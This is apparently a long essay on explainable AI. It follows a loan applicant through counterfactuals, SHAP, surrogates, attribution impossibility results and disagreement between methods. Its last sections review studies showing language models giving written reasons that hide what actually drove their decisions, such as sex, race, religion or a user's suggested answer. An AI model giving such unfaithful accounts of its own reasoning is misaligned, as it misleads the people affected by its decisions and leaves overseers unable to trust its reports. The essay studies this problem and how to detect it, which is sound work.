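But someone has to think of making that test. Ordinary test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcut. If 20 of 1,000 test pictures break the pattern, a model that gets only those 20 wrong still scores 98 per cent. The horse classifier had excellent test results, and the researchers cut out the tag only after a heatmap had drawn their attention to it. Once a developer suspects a fault, changing the input and watching the output is a stronger test than another explanation. The repair needs the same kind of test. Delzer and Bender cite independent comparisons in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the leading correction methods.

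## Which explanations give people a correct understanding of a model?

Suppose the bank tells Ana that it would have approved her if she had no debt. She can repeat this and still not know whether an income of 34 and a debt of 2 would have been enough, or whether the bank would refuse a neighbour with the same debt as hers but an income of 45. Someone who understood the model could answer both questions.

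Philosophers who write about explainable AI often describe understanding as an ability of this kind. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining it by what people can do. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) give the example of a person who has learned many facts about computers from a textbook but cannot work out that a computer stopped because its hard disk broke. We would hesitate to say that this person understands computers.

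Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that a person who understands something grasps its core dependencies, the factors that matter most. An apple falls because ripening weakens its stem and the Earth's gravity pulls it down. The moon's gravity also has a tiny effect, but a person can understand why apples fall without knowing about it.

An explanation can also feel illuminating without being correct. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) distinguishes whether an explanation makes "the light bulb go off in our head" from whether it matches what the model does. If the bank told Ana that it refuses people who owe €5,000, she might find this clear. But she would then expect the bank to refuse an applicant outside the district with the same debt and an income of 40. That applicant scores 30 and gets the loan.

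### Understanding the model and understanding borrowers

A person can understand the bank's formula completely and still not know why people fail to repay loans. The formula subtracts ten points from everyone in the district, and knowing this is enough to predict the bank's decisions. But the formula doesn't show whether living there has anything to do with repayment, or whether most of the bank's old loans in the district happened to date from a recession.

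Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls this gap link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models. Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world even from an opaque model, because the main difficulty is link uncertainty rather than the model's hidden inner workings. On this view, a loan officer would learn more about lending from a study of why people in the district default than from another look at the formula. As Jensen (2026) summarises the argument in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, until someone reduces the link uncertainty, the model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, which describes one way defaults might come about.

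In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) replies that closing this gap would not make a neural network fully intelligible. Even if researchers knew which features of the world each part of the network tracked, those features might be too complicated for people to make sense of.

Counterfactuals, attributions and surrogate models all describe the model. They can point to a link that needs investigating, such as one between address and repayment, but they cannot establish that it exists.

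### Should one explain a black box or replace it?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations making important decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Sullivan (2024) quotes Rudin's claim in *SIDEs* that such after-the-fact explanations "must be wrong". IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions* summarises the reasoning that if a simple copy of a model matched it everywhere, nobody would need the complicated original.

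In a 2021 lecture, Rudin defined an interpretable model as one with constraints, specific to its field, that make its computations easier to understand. She defined a black box as a formula that is proprietary or too complicated to understand. By this definition, the bank's formula is a black box to Ana, even though it is easy to calculate. Replacing a complex model with a simple one therefore helps the applicant only if the bank also discloses the simple one. As an example of the harm secrecy can do, Rudin cited Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS risk score.

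The usual objection to Rudin's proposal is that simple models are less accurate. In a 2020 talk, Rudin said that this does not seem to be true for high-stakes decisions, and that developers who understand a model can find its mistakes and make it more accurate. Fleisher accepts that interpretable models perform about as well in many uses, but notes that many developers see a clear advantage for neural networks in image recognition, translation and game playing. So the proposal suits a bank that works with a few dozen financial features better than a company that translates documents.

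Fleisher argues that a surrogate model, such as one produced by LIME, can help people understand a black-box model by serving as an idealised model of it. He is responding to what he calls the rationalisation objection. Because a surrogate uses a different algorithm from the model it explains, and sometimes produces a different output, critics conclude that it rationalises the model's decision instead of explaining it. Fleisher replies that scientific models often misrepresent their subjects too, yet still help people understand them. For example, physics teachers start with Newton's laws, which are slightly false, because they are easier to grasp than relativity and work well for large, slow objects.

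The false parts of such a model may not add to anyone's understanding, and may only make the true parts easier to use. Fleisher's reply to the critics would still hold, since a partly false model would still help people understand. *SIDEs* also starts from the observation that science does not demand strict truth, but looks for a way to separate idealisation from deception. *Idealization and Explainable AI* likewise says only that surrogates serve as idealisations "when things go well".

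### When a copy's errors do no harm

Whether things have gone well depends on the question someone wants to answer with the copy. Suppose an analyst at the bank leaves debt out and assumes that everyone owes the average amount, 5:

approximate score = income − 10 × district − 10

For applicants who owe between 4 and 6, this is wrong by at most two points. If the approximate score is below 18 or above 22, the decision it implies must be correct. In general, let $f$ be the model, $g$ the copy, $t$ the threshold and $\varepsilon$ the largest error in the cases of interest. The copy gives the right decision whenever

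$$|g(x)-f(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad|g(x)-t|>\varepsilon$$

The copy gives Ana a score of 10, so it correctly predicts her refusal. It also correctly predicts that she would still be refused with an income of 35. But if she cleared her debt, the copy would still give her 10, while the bank's model would give her 20. Clearing her debt would take her outside the range in which the copy's errors are small.

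A surrogate can even match the model's decision on every past applicant and still misrepresent how the model works. Suppose everyone in the district, and nobody outside it, belongs to Ana's minority. A surrogate that subtracts ten points for ethnicity, where the model subtracts them for address, would then reproduce every past decision. An auditor could safely use it to count how many minority applicants the bank had refused, but it would mislead Ana about whether moving would help, because it would wrongly predict that her score would stay the same.

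So the errors are harmless if the copy gives the right answers in all the cases the question covers, including hypothetical ones, and the person using it knows where it stops being accurate. Physicists know roughly at what speeds this happens to Newton's laws, but someone who receives a few LIME coefficients usually doesn't know their limits, which makes the comparison with physics less reassuring than Fleisher suggests.

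### Who needs to understand what?

Nyrup and Robinson define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. A system is explainable to the extent that someone can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for that purpose. Anyone who calls a model explainable should therefore be able to specify the audience, the purpose, the inferences needed, the information that would make those inferences possible, and who will supply it.

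Nyrup and Robinson apply their account to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. The Beijing hospital that used it reported 88 per cent accuracy on outside data. Eight patients recovered even though doctors had given them scores low enough for families to withdraw life support. The model had correctly predicted seven of these recoveries. Its developers said it had "good interpretability" and would reassure physicians and scientists about the importance of different predictors. On Nyrup and Robinson's account, this claim is incomplete until someone says what a physician should be able to infer. A physician deciding whether to continue treatment may need different information from a scientist investigating how the brain recovers.

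People sometimes need less explanation than developers expect. Nyrup and Robinson describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in the cause of a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause.

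On this view, a satisfying explanation still has to lead people to correct inferences. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh separate finding out what a decision mainly depended on from presenting this so that people can follow it. Experiments with users can test the presentation but cannot show what the model depends on. A counterfactual might be the clearest way to present a result that developers found by another method.

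### What an attribution leaves open

Ana's debt has a SHAP value of zero, but clearing it would get her the loan. A zero attribution therefore doesn't mean that changing the feature would have no effect on the model's output, although many people read it that way. Many also take a positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem with these readings is much more general.

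Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference case to the person's case.

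A lender that scores applicants only on income shows why these properties cause trouble. Suppose half its applicants earn 30 thousand and half earn 60 thousand, and the model gives them scores of 10 and 30. The average score is 20, so an applicant who earns 30 thousand gets an attribution of −10. The attribution would be the same whether the score rose or fell by one point for each extra thousand between 25 and 35 thousand, because the curve can change slope after that and still reach 30 points at 60 thousand. A small raise would therefore improve the applicant's score under one model and lower it under the other, even though the attribution is the same.

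The reverse can also happen. If people who earn 60 scored 10 instead of 30, the average score would be 10 and the attribution would be zero, even though the model would be unchanged for incomes near 30.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a test between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the score rises or that it falls near the applicant's income. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both take the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any rule that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

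$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 50 per cent for each. A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time about rising scores can guarantee at most 10 per cent for falling ones.

The theorem requires some of the cases used for the average to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also requires a family of models flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. Linear models are not, so someone who knows that the bank's formula is linear, and knows the average applicant, can work out the weights from Ana's non-zero SHAP values. The theorem applies to any applicant, whereas the recourse theorem by Fokkema and colleagues concerns points where the right advice switches direction.

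A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that LIME helped people judge the direction of an effect and SHAP did not. On images, every method was about as accurate as guessing.

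Their alternative is to change the input many times and observe the output. If the output is known to change no faster than a certain rate, enough queries will reveal whether it depends on a feature. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries detect a model's sensitivity to a group of ten pixels more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. A developer can easily run that many. Ana would need far fewer to test whether the model's output depends on her debt, but the bank would have to allow her to run them.

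### When does an explanation rule anything out?

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a weaker requirement than Bilodeau and colleagues do. An explanation only has to rule out some model behaviour that the prediction alone left possible.

They start with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the output for one person narrows this to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give that output. Learning the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models for which the explanation is also correct. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample $S$ of $n$ cases,

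$$\Pr\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right)>0$$

Here $|_S$ means that we look only at the models' outputs on the sample. The formula means that there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a pattern of outputs that was possible before.

Suppose Ana knows nothing about the bank's model and hears that it would have approved her with no debt. It might still refuse her if she owed a single euro, and it could treat every other applicant in any way. The counterfactual gives the model's decision at only one point, and a random sample of continuous values will almost never include that point. Günther and colleagues prove that such counterfactuals are uninformative if the model can be any continuous function or a decision tree of any depth. SHAP values and imperfect anchors are also uninformative for trees of unlimited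 depth. An anchor that holds 95 per cent of the time does not show which cases are exceptions, so these could include any finite set of cases. Collecting more explanations does not help if their number is finite.

All these methods become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough. Suppose the bank tells Ana that with an income of 34 and no debt she would score 24, and that each €1,000 of debt lowers a score by at most two points. She can then conclude that at that income she could keep €2,000 of debt and still get the loan. The second statement lets her extend a fact about one hypothetical applicant to many others. In the earlier example, the counterfactual was enough for Ana to choose between two possible formulas because she had already ruled out all others.

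A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest is informative even for complex models, since it implies that the model would refuse anyone closer to Ana than that. Günther and colleagues say that practical methods do not guarantee this, because they search by trial and error. For linear models, though, the exact search by Ustun and colleagues proves that no other permitted action would take less effort.

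The definition counts only what a recipient can exclude with certainty. Ana may reasonably think it unlikely that a bank would approve an applicant with no debt and refuse the same applicant with a debt of one euro, and a counterfactual then gives her some evidence about nearby cases. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work, and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful hints when exploring data or debugging. Their results apply even when the bank is honest and computes everything correctly, and they matter most when someone has to rely on an explanation without being able to test it.

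### When methods disagree

Data scientists often find that two explanation methods give different accounts of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed practitioners for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84 per cent said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any.

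Some disagreements are harmless. SHAP gives Ana's debt a zero and LIME gives it −2, but both are right because they answer different questions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* gives developers a way to control how much explanations disagree when they train a model. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but agreement does not make the explanations correct. SHAP and Integrated Gradients could agree perfectly and still mislead people about the effect of a small change.

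*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (placing every pair of features in order) at once. Suppose the bank records both yearly income and monthly pay, which is always a twelfth of it. One version of the model might use only income and another only monthly pay, with identical results. A faithful ranking has to put income above pay for the first version and below it for the second, so it changes if the bank retrains the model and gets the other version. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one version or leave the two features unordered.

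This matters more to a researcher who takes the top-ranked feature to be the main cause of defaults than to someone who wants to understand the version the bank uses now, since a ranking can be faithful to that version.

### Can people predict what a model will do?

If understanding is an ability, experiments can test it by asking people to predict a model's output. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 participants types of models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants worked out the output for a given input, or said how a small change to the input would affect it. They made more mistakes as the number of operations increased. The bank's formula takes two multiplications and two subtractions. A linear model with thirty weighted features takes 59 operations, so it may be interpretable in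 principle but too long for most people to follow.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested whether seeing inside a model helps. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, and half of each group also saw its weights. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

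People who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors. But those who saw all eight weights made larger errors than people who saw no weights. The same happened in a second experiment with lower prices. The researchers noticed the eight-feature result only when they went back over the data, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the two-feature model's advantage, which they had predicted. Still, it suggests that showing people all of a model's weights can leave them with a worse understanding of the model than practice alone.

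Being able to predict the model's estimates did not help people notice when it was wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, which made its estimate far too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this estimate less than people who did not, although the weights showed where the error came from. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so the weights had probably distracted people from noticing this. Participants had to know something about apartments as well as about the model to see the mistake.

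Confidence is a poor guide to how well people understand or use a model. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the model when they saw its two weights than when they saw eight features and no weights, yet they followed its predictions no more closely. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study felt they understood the charts but missed more than half of the planted problems. Asking Ana whether an explanation was clear would therefore not reveal whether she understood the model. A better test would be to ask her what the bank would decide if she earned 34 and owed 2.

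### Should understanding come first?

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should aim at understanding before recourse, partly because knowing the main reasons for a refusal also helps people plan and can reveal bias. Because the aim is to describe the model, they would allow counterfactuals that nobody could act on, such as being ten years younger, if the model learned to treat people differently by age.

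Huang and Grote reply that the main reason for a decision may not be the one a person needs to challenge it, because a minor factor can also tip the result. One way Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest finding the main reasons is to combine counterfactuals from many people and look for features that matter consistently, but this makes the problem worse. At Ana's bank, only one applicant in five lives in the district, so such a summary might list income and debt, which explain most of the bank's decisions well, and leave out the address, even though its ten points changed Ana's result.

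The objection is strong against a short list of main reasons but weaker against full understanding. If Ana could predict the bank's decision for any applicant, she would also know what it would have decided if she had lived elsewhere. But few explanations give anyone that ability, and people find it hard to use even eight visible weights. If the bank can tell her only a few things, the ones that best help her predict most decisions may leave out what she needs for a complaint.

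Even fully understanding a model would not always be enough to challenge its decisions. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies the obstacles to contesting automated decisions. In the cases it examined, lack of access to evidence accounted for 74 per cent and opacity for only 7 per cent. Ana could know the bank's formula and still not know that the bank had recorded a debt she repaid in January.

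## Can a language model's own explanation serve these goals?

Suppose Ana's bank replaces its formula with a large language model that reads each application and answers "approve" or "refuse". If Ana asks why it refused her, the model can reply in clear English that her debts were high for her income. But a clear reply doesn't show that her debts affected the decision.

A self-explanation is a reason that a model gives for its own output. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model can also explain another system's output by turning a SHAP attribution or a counterfactual into prose. Someone can check that prose against the computed result. No such result exists for a self-explanation or a chain of thought, so researchers have to test them by experiment.

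### Comparing stated reasons with behaviour

The usual test is to change one feature of the input, see whether the output changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention that feature. The bank could resubmit Ana's application with a different address. If the model now approves it, and neither explanation mentions her address, the explanations have left out a factor that decided the case. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the bank would have to run both versions of the application repeatedly.

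Turpin and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2023. They asked models to choose between two people in ambiguous situations, and added weak evidence that could make either choice look reasonable. The models sometimes made stereotyped choices and justified them with the weak evidence. In a similar test in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

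Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For a concept $C$ in a question $x$, such as the candidates' sexes, they define

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb{C}'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\right)$$

where $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question with one of them substituted, and $Y$ is the model's answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. In the nurse example, the percentages give sex an effect of about 0.42, while the share of explanations that mention it is zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between each concept's effect and how often the explanations present it as influential.

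On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The uncertainty was large, and all three models are now old. The scores also don't show which influences the explanations omitted. GPT-3.5 had the highest scores, but its explanations more often omitted social bias. GPT-4o's more often omitted what looked like the effect of safety training. When asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, GPT-4o declined to choose and cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, it often chose one, although the question was no less ambiguous. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had already found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation.

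More recent models still have the problem. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion but at most once in four attempts without it. Each model had to end its response by naming any information it had relied on. Nine of the eleven named an influential suggestion only 1 to 31 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 named it 55 per cent of the time, but also named the suggestion in 23 per cent of cases where it had made no difference.

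If GPT-5.5 gave 100 answers that depended on a suggestion and 100 that did not, it would credit the suggestion in 78 of the 200, 23 of them wrongly. Of the other 122 answers, 45 would depend on the suggestion. Whether GPT-5.5 credits the suggestion would therefore not be reliable evidence of whether any one answer depends on it.

Training can help a model report what influenced its answer. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on their own responses, in which they had corrected only the final line, which states what the answer relied on. For Qwen3-8B, that line's accuracy, averaged over influenced and uninfluenced answers, rose from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.86. Training the same model to acknowledge the influence in its chain of thought gave an accuracy of 0.74 in the chain of thought but left the final line at 0.50, so someone who saw only the answer would have gained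 nothing. Training on user suggestions alone also made the models worse at reporting other influences, so a bank could not assume that such training would make its model report the effect of an address.

### Does the suggested change reverse the decision?

For recourse, the bank could ask its language model what Ana would have to change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such self-generated counterfactuals on three tasks with two to four features each: predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. They recorded each model's prediction for every possible combination of features, which let them find the nearest counterfactual exactly. They then submitted the model's suggestion in a new conversation, so that its earlier answer could not influence the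 result.

When the researchers asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the suggestions usually worked but changed far more than necessary. For house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When they asked for the smallest such change, most suggestions were too small to reverse the prediction. On the income task, the average success rate across seven models dropped from 97 to 36 per cent. The table shows o3's results. Overshoot is the unnecessary part of the change, as a share of the greatest distance possible in the data, averaged over the suggestions that worked.

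| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot when asked for any change | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| Overshoot when asked for the smallest change | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Nearest counterfactual found when asked for any change | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest counterfactual found when asked for the smallest change | 26% | 24% | 18% |

If the bank's language model made the same decisions as the old formula, its explanation might be that Ana needs an income of 60 and no debt. Meeting those conditions would give her a score of 50 and get her approved, but she would have raised her income unnecessarily. Or its advice might be to reduce her debt to 4, which would give her 12 points and another refusal.

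Larger models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked each of ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that it would classify them differently. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But they compared sizes only within two older model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and did not find the smallest edit that would have succeeded. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on their stricter test.

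The bank can run the suggested application through the model before writing to Ana, which easily catches advice that fails. That test doesn't show whether a smaller change would also have worked. To find out, the bank has to try many alternatives and use the language model only to decide each one, as Mayne and colleagues did to find the nearest counterfactual. It also has to limit the search to changes Ana can make.

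### Would the reasons reveal an inadmissible feature?

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know whether the decision depended on something it should not have. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models treated the pairs almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

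The written reasoning gave no sign of this. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but neither method found any mention of race or sex. They then looked at 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its reasoning did not acknowledge either factor for any of these CVs.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of omission in loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application associated them with a minority religion instead of the majority one. Over 2,500 applications, that is a net difference of about 92 approvals. Where the decision changed, only 12 per cent of the responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio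 as a decisive problem in one response and said good credit outweighed it in the other. An applicant given the first response would probably have disputed the ratio, which was the same in both applications.

Some models mention such features. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, and GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6 per cent. But a mention can also mislead. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, a claim that can be checked only by comparing decisions.

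The direction of the bias depends on the model and the decision. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models for one-word decisions on about 24,000 pairs of applications with distinctively Black or White names. The 2023 model GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex.

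In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries from CVs, and all five gave men higher estimates on average. The CVs described men and women in different words, such as "technical lead" and "people manager", which explained much of the gap. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter. Those details rarely had a significant effect on how warm or assertive the wording of the recommendations was. A woman who compared her recommendation with a man's could therefore miss the difference in estimated salary.

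These results support Huang and Grote's proposal to let people test their own counterfactuals. A single test of a language model is weak evidence, because the answer might have changed by chance. Ana would need repeated runs, or a study of many applicants like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues. A letter that only repeats the model's stated reasons may break the law, since both the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment and the US credit rules require the reasons that actually applied.

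### Does written reasoning help developers find faults?

Written reasoning reveals some of what influences a model. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models discussed many factors that affected their hiring decisions, such as international experience or how near a candidate lived. An engineer can use such passages as leads, but cannot conclude that the model ignores a feature just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

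Arcuschin and colleagues therefore built a test that does not depend on the model's account. A second language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might matter. The software then creates versions of many applications with and without each feature, and checks whether the decisions differ more than chance would explain. It discards features that the tested model cites as reasons in more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. The test rediscovered biases by race and sex, and found others that nobody had specified in advance. For example, three models approved more loans when the application suggested that the applicant was proficient in English.

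To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases, either openly or without mentioning them. The method detected 34 of the 40 unmentioned biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated. However, it can find only features that the second model suggests, and it does not show whether a feature is a legitimate reason for the decision.

Asking a model for its reasoning can also change the behaviour a developer wants to inspect. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, three models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the prompt told them to be highly selective. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs from Singapore, with and without a request for a rationale, and reports that asking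 for explanations may amplify bias. If a bank's system normally gives one-word answers, a developer who turns on written reasoning to look for a fault may be studying different decisions from the ones the system normally makes.

Karvonen and Marks also found gaps in four open models. They reduced these gaps to below 2.5 points by adjusting the models' internal representations of race and sex, without using the models' written reasoning.

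### Better predictions or more trust?

Self-explanations look more useful when the goal is to predict a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted how it would answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured

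$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, they remove a quarter of the errors, and the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.25.

The gain was between 0.11 and 0.37 for all 18 models, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. Another model could also supply most of this information. When the researchers substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was still about nine-tenths as large. The difference suggests that models have some information about their own behaviour that other models lack.

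Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading: all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

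The predictors in this study were language models, and people may learn less from the same text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested people as well as models. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive, but the experiment covered only one domain.

People may also follow a model without being able to predict it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with help from simulated models that preferred certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. The experiment measured trust in the recommendations and did not isolate the effect of explanations.

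A more convincing explanation can be less faithful, so judging explanations by whether they make sense can favor the less reliable ones. In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key evidence for their classification before editing the text. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages people considered important, but they reversed the model's decision less often.

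### Putting computed explanations into prose

A language model can also rewrite the output of another explanation method for someone who cannot read a table of SHAP values. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that a nurse gains little from learning that a patient's age contributed +0.12 to a recommended dose, and needs to know why the recommendation makes medical sense. They base their design principles on theories of explanation, fieldwork with six nursing staff in Germany and interviews with six AI experts. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, similarly propose using established methods to compute the explanation and a language model to put it into everyday language.

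Unlike a table, prose can add context and answer follow-up questions. But interviews about what people need do not measure how often the prose misstates the computed result. Meske and colleagues themselves ask how to keep such explanations faithful, and who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect one informs an important decision.

A language model can introduce errors when it puts SHAP values into words. Under the old formula, Ana's values were −10 for income, 0 for debt and −8 for district. An accurate explanation would tell her that, compared with the average applicant, she lost ten points on income and eight on district, and that her debt was average. A language model might shorten the last part to "your debt did not affect the decision", which is false, since she would have got the loan without the debt. It might also add that people in her district often miss payments, which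 sounds like a reason for the penalty but isn't supported by the SHAP values.

Software that compares the numbers in the letter with the SHAP output would miss both errors. The bank could catch the first by setting Ana's debt to zero and running the formula again. To catch the second, someone has to check that every claim in the letter comes from the computed explanation or from another source the bank can produce. Even an accurate letter would have the limits of the explanation method it is based on, so Ana would not learn from a SHAP-based letter that she should repay her debt.
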